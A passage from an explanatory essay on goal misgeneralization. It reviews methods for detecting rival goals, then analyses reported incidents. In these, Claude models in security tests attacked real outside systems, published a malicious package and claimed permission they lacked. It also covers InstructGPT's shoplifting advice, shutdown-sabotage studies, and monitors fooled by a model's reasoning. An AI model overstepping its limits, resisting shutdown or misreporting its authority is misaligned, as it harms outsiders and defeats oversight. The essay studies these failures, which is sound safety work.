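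The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of the levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't say how often it died and how often it ran past the coin. The person also chose only between the coin and the right-hand end as the goal, which could not distinguish "coin" from "round yellow thing". Choosing among 100 candidate goals would take at least seven yes-or-no answers.

ACE is a proprietary product of Aligned AI, the company Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman listed as their affiliation. The CoinRun paper doesn't explain how the algorithm finds its two candidates, so nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

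### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents an algorithm that a system can use to find rival extensions. Its example is a classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could get every training picture right by looking at either the animal or the background.

DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head has to label the training pictures correctly. The heads also see unlabelled pictures from the new setting, some of which might show cows on sand. Training pushes the heads' answers on these pictures towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer gives little help in predicting another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could always give the opposite answer to another head on the new pictures while relying on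 exactly the same features.

A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the head that gets the most of them right. In the cow and camel example, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds, with training data in which the background always matched the bird. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. DivDis got 82.4%, while two separately trained networks got 34.8%. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy feature, so training a second one doesn't reliably produce a different candidate.

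Language models can have a similar problem. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines models that write programs from vague descriptions. On average, their answers were 2.79 times as inconsistent for vague descriptions as for the original ones. But on a large share of the vague tasks, a model's repeated answers all followed one interpretation. A tester who got ten matching programs in ten tries could wrongly conclude that the description was clear.

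*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of ACE for classifiers. It starts from the idea that rival concepts often agree even in a new setting. The method finds the new cases on which the heads already come closest to disagreeing, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those cases only. The user has to set a minimum in advance for the mix rate, which is the true share of new cases on which the concepts disagree.

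The batch of 100 objects from the rube example has a mix rate of 40%, because "red" and "cube" disagree about 10 red eggs and 30 blue cubes. If the user sets the minimum at 10%, the method by default looks for 5 objects that are red but not cubes and 5 that are cubes but not red, and the batch contains enough of both. If the user sets the minimum at 50%, the method needs 25 of each. Since there are only 10 red eggs, the method would have to push the heads to disagree about at least 15 other objects for no good reason.

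The experiments show the same sensitivity. Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 50% did better than its rivals when the true mix rate was 50% or more, but poorly when it was lower. DivDis was best at a mix rate of 50% and got worse on either side. ACE's error on held-out data partly indicates when the minimum is too high, but Daniels and colleagues admit that their rule for using it is rather ad hoc. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree on the basis of unrelated features. Training two heads to disagree therefore doesn't guarantee that either will learn what people intended.

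Adding more heads may not help. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that the best learning algorithm for such methods depends on the unlabelled data, and that choosing the second-best one can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Using more candidates did not make up for this loss. As with Armstrong's natural refactorings, which extensions are found depends largely on what the learner learns easily.

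An evaluator who receives a finished network can look for rival models without training a new one from scratch. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds small adjustable layers to a trained classifier and searches their settings for variants with similar accuracy but different predictions. The variants show what the training data left open, but the evaluator still has to test the original network to find out which possibility it follows.

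Keeping several candidates can also help when the failure has little to do with goals. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that adapt to corrupted pictures, without labels, by making their own predictions more confident. In five runs on blurred images, the classifiers ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Blur is more like the contrast change that made a CoinRun agent lose its skill than like a moved coin. The paper's method adapts several versions at once and averages their predictions, which improved results by 1% to 4%. Like the prudent agent in CoinRun, it hedges between the candidates but doesn't identify which one is right.

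### Putting the disagreement into training

Designers can move the coin in some training levels instead of waiting until after training to test with a moved coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed randomly, then counted how often each agent missed the coin and reached the end in test levels. Randomizing the coin in 2% of training levels, as mentioned earlier, greatly reduced that number, and more randomization reduced it further.

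Deaths and stuck agents were counted separately, in the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. The comparison therefore shows that wrong goals became less common in the new setting, but it doesn't show whether the agents' skill changed there.

The two per cent figure does not hold in general. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

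Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a small share of informative levels may not be enough, and propose a way to make better use of them. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce performance on the true goal by more than a margin C. These levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment. The researchers assume that training finds a policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Their first theorem is that if α is no greater than ε, training can produce a policy that is perfect for the proxy in deployment but falls short on the true goal there by more than β × C.

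Suppose the score for each level runs from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.02, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other 99%. Even if it scores 0 instead of a possible 1 in every distinguishing level, it loses only 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of the deployment levels are distinguishing and the margin is 0.5, the same policy can lose more than 0.45 on average in deployment. The theorem shows only that a good average score doesn't rule out this policy, not that training will find it.

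The proposed alternative is to minimize regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = the best possible expected score in θ − the expected score of π in θ.

During training, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels that gives the agent the most regret, and the agent learns to keep that regret small. If the agent ignores a coin in the middle of a level, the adversary can keep choosing such levels until the agent learns to get the coin.

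The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best result in this contest is also within ε of the best possible score in deployment. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has a worst-case regret of 0. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including deployment.

This proof bounds how much reward the agent can lose for any reason, without referring to the proxy, so the guarantee covers lost skills as well as wrong goals. It is a useful example for the argument that the two failures have a common cause, because a designer could guard against both without telling them apart.

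The guarantee holds only if the deployment levels are among those the adversary can choose and the reward is correct in the rare levels where the goals disagree. A designer who has never considered whether a yellow gem is better than a red line can't supply that reward, even if the adversary finds a level where the choice matters.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried practical versions of the method in three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a game with keys and chests, where most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

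Ordinary training, which draws levels at random, produced wrong goals in the corner and chest games unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the candidate goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game at 1%.

The strongest method let the adversary edit levels and gave it the exact best score for each one. It was very robust in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But exact best scores are only available when a program can solve the level. The practical substitute was the highest score that any run had achieved in that level, and this failed badly with keys and chests. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, the estimate puts its regret near zero and the adversary does not select the level. With this estimate, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary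 training.

An adversary that could only replay levels from the ordinary supply was no help when none of those levels distinguished the candidate goals. Even then, one that could edit levels, for example by moving the cheese, could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. But someone had to allow the right kind of edits, which requires some idea of how the candidate goals might differ.

### Cheese inside the network

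An agent can run past a coin because it has no internal record of where the coin is, or because that record doesn't affect its choice. In the earlier flight-booking example, this was the difference between not recording the airline and recording it but giving it a weight of 0. Looking inside the network could show which explanation is correct.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner.

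The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right about 71% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a prediction based on three distances. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. No single goal describes this agent well, and a tester could make either "cheese" or "corner" look like the better description by choosing the mazes.

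About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To check whether these channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced their contents with numbers recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

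They could also redirect the agent by hand. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, although this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

The channels marked the cheese in places where it had never been in training. So when the agent heads for the corner instead, the likely explanation is that its network has located the cheese but something else determines its choice. This is evidence against the idea that this agent wants the cheese but can't recognize it in a new place. The same may not be true of the CoinRun agent, but a researcher could look for similar channels in its network.

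Mini and colleagues call what they found a goal representation, which is a slight overstatement. Raising the number changes where the network represents the cheese, but not how strongly the agent prefers cheese to the corner. An agent that avoided cheese would also need to track its location. To edit the goal itself, the researchers would have to find the part of the network that determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

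### The next step in a language model

More recent work looks for goals inside language models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They tested whether the model selects its next task before it starts writing the code.

The researchers focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier text to later text. They recorded the heads' outputs just before the model wrote one check in one programming language, then inserted those outputs when the model was about to write a different check in another language. They searched for a small set of heads whose outputs made the model write the first check in the second language, and found 122. Using two languages ruled out heads that only stored the next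 few symbols, because those symbols would differ between languages.

Inserting the output of these heads into a separate run of the same model let it describe the coming task in words. The descriptions were informative about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time by the indentation of the new line. Another language model judged the descriptions and gave credit for partial matches, so these scores are somewhat generous.

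Finding one place that carries a goal doesn't show that it is the only one, so removing it may not remove the goal. When Sen Sharma and colleagues next hid the task description from the other heads in the later layers, the 122 heads were enough for the model to continue mostly as before. The model also continued mostly as before when they hid the description from only those 122 heads. Its performance dropped sharply only when they hid it from 250 heads.

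These goals were also instructions in the prompt, and the model was following them correctly. The study shows that a model can represent its next step in a form that researchers can read and change, but it does not show which goal the model would pursue if its instructions fitted two.

Arghal and colleagues studied how their grid-walking language model represented its surroundings. They could recover a coarse map from its internal activity, with the approximate positions of the model and its target. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a wrong move might come from an error in the map. When the model reasoned in words before acting, the map became less prominent and information about the next move became more prominent. A researcher who looked for the map only then could wrongly conclude that it was missing.

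### How long the list of features is

All this evidence depends on how a researcher divides a network's activity into features. The maze researchers picked out whole channels by eye. Researchers studying larger networks often use a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each of the network's internal states from a few features in a list whose length the researcher chooses.

Training encourages the tool to use as few entries at a time as possible, which is one reason features split. With a short list, a coin beside a wall might take two entries, "coin" and "wall". A longer list has room for a single entry, "coin beside a wall", that covers the same situation. The general entry for coins may then split into several specific ones, as the entry for punctuation did.

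An agent might go to coins beside walls and ignore coins in the open. An evaluator using the short list would find a "coin" feature that affects the agent's moves only some of the time, and might report that the agent pursues coins unreliably. An evaluator using the longer list might find that "coin beside a wall" always affects the agent's moves and "coin in the open" never does, and would then report that the agent pursues the first feature but only represents the second. The difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard raised about the mouse and its cheese therefore applies to internal evidence too.

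The longer list is better for this imaginary agent because it predicts which coins the agent will go for. But a list with a separate entry for every level would predict nothing about a new level. One remedy is to check whether a result holds at several list lengths. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* offers a way to do this by training short and long lists together, so that general features survive alongside specific ones.

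The choice of images is just as important. If a researcher trains the autoencoder only on levels where the coin is beside the end wall, the coin and the wall always appear together, and a single entry can stand for both. The autoencoder then can't show which of the two the agent pursues. Like the agent, it needs some training levels with the coin elsewhere to distinguish them.

### What an evaluation should report

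A verdict of goal misgeneralization depends on choices that the evaluator has to make. If the evaluator states them, another evaluator can change one and check whether the verdict still holds. The table lists what a report should include, with the entries that the ACE experiment in CoinRun would need.

| Item | What to state | In the ACE experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designers wanted, and whether they had decided this before the test | Get the coin |
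| Rival goals | Each alternative the evaluator considered, and where it came from | Get to the right-hand end, one of two candidates that the algorithm produced |
| Feature vocabulary | The properties that describe each situation and, for internal evidence, the tool and the length of its list | "Coin" and "right-hand end" as people see them in screen images; no internal evidence |
| Tuning budget | How much prompting or retraining the system received, and how well it then did | One choice between two images and 100,000 steps of training, after which the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels |
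| Test settings | Where the system ran, how those settings differed from training, and what a simple rule would have scored there | 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place, where always going right scored 55.50% |

The report should also say if the evaluator added a rival goal, such as "follow this route" on the grid, after watching the runs. A rival goal that the evaluator wrote down beforehand could have failed the test, so its success is stronger evidence.

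## Language-model agents that misjudged their situation

In 2026 Anthropic published two different diagnoses of the same failure in its Claude language models. During security tests, the models had acted against real outside systems, although their prompts described a closed exercise. In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup. By September it had replayed parts of the runs under altered conditions and judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

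Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of work. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machines. In every prompt, the evaluators told the model that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it could reach the real internet. No prompt listed the machines that belonged to the exercise, so the evaluators had left out part of the intended goal, which is the first thing an evaluation should report.

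Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a real public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. An unreleased research model attacked unrelated outsiders, and so did an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 after it had accidentally made its own target unreachable. The Opus 4.6 version first tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times.

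### How the models weighed the evidence

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Mythos 5 considered early on that the internet might be real, and reasoned that publishing a package would then be "NOT okay". But it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When real security scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were scripted actors.

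Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system by showing separate copies of it each output from the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the output as real for only 1% of its actions. It treated the output as simulated for 72% and did not address the question for 27%. By the quick-tuning test, the model had the ability to recognize a real system, since a change of prompt elicited it.

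The researchers then returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and inserted signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the real repository, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

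The research model tested at length whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. A separate copy of the model counted 66% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while the original reasoning had counted 31%. Much later, the model recognized the name of a real company and stopped.

When the researchers interrupted Opus 4.7 with questions, it correctly said in 89% of its answers that the company was real. It also said in 75% of them that it had permission to access the company's system, but when they asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

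### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated, and none had pursued a goal of its own. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed poor operational security but also cited two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

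The September assessment calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic says it was wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It bases its new conclusion on how differently the models read the evidence in context and out of context, and on their persistence when their actions might do harm. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

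One can restate this verdict in terms of goal misgeneralization, although Anthropic does not. If the intended goal was to find the secret without harming outsiders, the models competently pursued only the first half. But this restatement describes the outcome without explaining it, and at least three explanations are possible.

| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model misjudged a fact | Making the facts plain changes what it does |
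| The model cared too little whether the fact was true | It describes its surroundings accurately and carries on regardless |
| "Permitted target" had always coincided with "simulated target" or "reachable target", and they came apart | Its actions depend on whichever property it uses as a sign of permission |

The research model fits the first explanation best. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had recognized the company, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Adding a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real raised this rate to 100%, while adding one that it was simulated lowered the rate to 0%. However, the model read the evidence in the direction that let it continue, so its mistake wasn't random. It also always stopped within four turns of losing its original target when the researchers gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty.

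Mythos 5 gives more support to the second explanation, because signs of a real system changed its statements without changing its actions. Still, belief and concern are hard to separate. Suppose an agent gains B if a target is simulated and does harm H if it is real, which has probability p. Going ahead makes sense only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B / (B + H).

If the harm is 99 times as large as the gain, the agent should stop once p, the chance that its target is real, passes 1%. If it counts the harm as only 9 times as large, it can continue until p reaches 10%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put this chance at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. An agent with enough concern for outsiders would have treated 5% as a reason to stop. In 56% of similar exchanges, the model shifted to certainty that it was in a simulation.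 It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Indifference doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior either. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came last, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, where starting a course of action makes the model continue it.

The third explanation, which is an inference from Anthropic's evidence, is that the failure was splintering. In most training exercises, any machine the model could reach would have been both simulated and permitted. The configuration error separated these properties. Opus 4.7 seems to have inferred permission from reachability, since it argued that the company must be part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company from inside the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real barely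 changed the model's rate of action against it, from 69% to 67%. A notice forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to 0%.

Mythos 5's behaviour may have depended on whether it thought its environment was simulated. Anthropic reports that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias its models towards assuming they are in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that a website or application was fake. The model was right about this, so those episodes gave it no evidence that the same reasoning would be dangerous elsewhere. But such behaviour became less common as training went on, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

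Anthropic later built an exercise on a simulated internet where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, so a target could be both simulated and forbidden. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. The models may have taken "simulated" to mean "permitted", but the results would also fit if they used the simulation as an excuse. An exercise that could be solved within the permitted scope would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that equated "simulated" with "permitted" might still attack forbidden targets, whereas one that used the simulation only as an excuse would have no reason to.

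### Advice on shoplifting

In a much older case, training itself may have rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed tips. GPT-3, the model it came from, responded to the same question with a list of similar questions, including one about getting away with murder. GPT-3's reply was less harmful only because it didn't answer the question.

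Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that few of its training questions were harmful, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" earned about the same reward. The model then followed the simpler goal when asked about shoplifting and gave an informative answer.

However, the people who rated InstructGPT's answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the model did what training had rewarded. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that some raters favoured such harmful answers and others opposed them. Shah and colleagues therefore left the case undecided.

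Both diagnoses predict the same answer, so the evidence for choosing between them would have to come from the training records. If raters had consistently marked down harmful advice, a wrong goal would be the better diagnosis.

Anthropic could examine such records for Claude, and they are mixed. Some training tasks could not be solved because of design flaws, and models tried undesirable actions in order to complete them. In a simplified simulation, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the released models did. So flawed feedback can produce this kind of behaviour. But milder biased reasoning fell from 3.4% to 2.0% of episodes over Mythos 5's training, which suggests that the training wasn't consistently rewarding such reasoning.

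### Instructions that conflict

Several studies change the instructions to test whether a model has an unwanted goal or is uncertain about its user's intent. In a Palisade Research environment, a model works through math problems until it receives a warning that requesting the next one will shut down its machine. Some models have sabotaged the shutdown, which could be a sign of a goal of self-preservation.

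Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version of this test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes under each condition and counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately. It did so in 7% of episodes at first, and in 84% when they instructed it beforehand, in the prompt, to allow a shutdown. When they added that this took priority over the problems, compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% even when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one.

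If survival had been the model's main aim, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more. The researchers conclude that the original instructions were ambiguous and that the model was trying to finish its task. They don't rule out that it had a mild preference for survival or recognized that it was being tested. In 89% of the episodes where it disobeyed the first warning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

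A commenter objected that a model can obey a clear instruction and still have reasoned that a shutdown would interfere with its task. The same reasoning could lead it to take other harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid. This is a good reason to doubt that the clearer prompt fixes the problem. It is a weaker objection to the diagnosis, because an aim of finishing the task explains the results without a separate aim of staying alive.

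*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, in which some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The instruction's wording affected the results, and models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers usually put their general rules, than in the user's message. A tester who tried only one wording could therefore mistake a misunderstanding for a persistent goal.

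### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that a system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while an incoherent one should fail in different ways. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is total variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

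Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples each. Errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Among answers to the same questions, the longer ones also had more scattered errors, although their accuracy was similar, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors on easy questions and, with some noise, more scattered errors on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

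Bias isn't the same as a wrong goal, though. An agent that gets stuck against the same wall in every run makes a consistent error, which counts as bias, but it has lost its skill. An agent that learned two conflicting goals might pursue one in some runs and the other in the rest, which would count as variance. Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. The second part corresponds to the flawed feedback that may explain InstructGPT's advice.

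Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can mislead people about larger models. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five of ten questions and is right 80% of the time on the others. Its incoherence is about 17%. A stronger model that is right 95% of the time on all ten has an incoherence of about 100%, because none of its errors are consistent, even though it departs from its usual answer half as often as the weak model does.

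The ratio correctly describes the few errors that remain, but it doesn't show that the stronger model behaves less consistently. Graham and colleagues tested three model families on the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test. In two families, the ratio was higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed, were lower for the largest model in all three.

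Graham and colleagues also point out that a coherent model can give varying answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions intended to avoid both problems, asked each one 20 times, and had another language model group the answers into incompatible positions. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which researchers often use to study misaligned AI, averaged about 2.4. It gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was.

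That model also scored 16 percentage points lower on school mathematics, so lost skill might explain some of its contradictions. But other narrowly trained models contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability. Counting harmful answers would not distinguish a model with a steady wrong goal from one that switches between characters, because both could give the same number.

Repeated sampling also changes the interpretation of the Claude incidents. In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the research model had stopped by itself, while Opus 4.7 had not. But the research model backed off in only 5.5% of the later replays, which suggests that it had stopped by chance. Opus 4.7 behaved more consistently, as all four of its runs led to an attack on the same company.

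### Choosing a remedy

If a false belief caused the harm, the remedy is to give the model accurate information and isolate the test from the internet. Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented the incidents. But accurate information alone would not have been enough for Mythos 5, because it acted the same way in the replays where it acknowledged that the target might be real.

If a model gives too little weight to the harm it might do, designers can reward it for stopping. Anthropic has training tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a later comparison, a grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for a checkpoint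 midway through training, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, and 2.8 for a version trained from the same midway checkpoint with more of these tasks.

If permission and simulation coincided in training but no longer do, the training tasks should include simulated targets that are forbidden and realistic ones that are permitted. These would separate the two features, as moving the coin in CoinRun separated the coin from the end of the level. If the feedback was wrong, more training on the same tasks could make the agent's behavior worse, so the designers have to repair or remove those tasks first. Similarly, InstructGPT's developers would have needed to give their raters different instructions, because more ratings of the same kind might have reinforced the shoplifting advice.

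The diagnosis also affects how to monitor a model. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that accepts a model's account of its beliefs will tend to miss a failure in which those beliefs are biased.

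It is hard to tell whether any of these remedies has worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, so a configuration error can't explain that case. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The models may have improved through training or recognized that they were being tested. A model that has learned to avoid harm and one that has learned to avoid harm only when observed will behave the same way in a simulated test.
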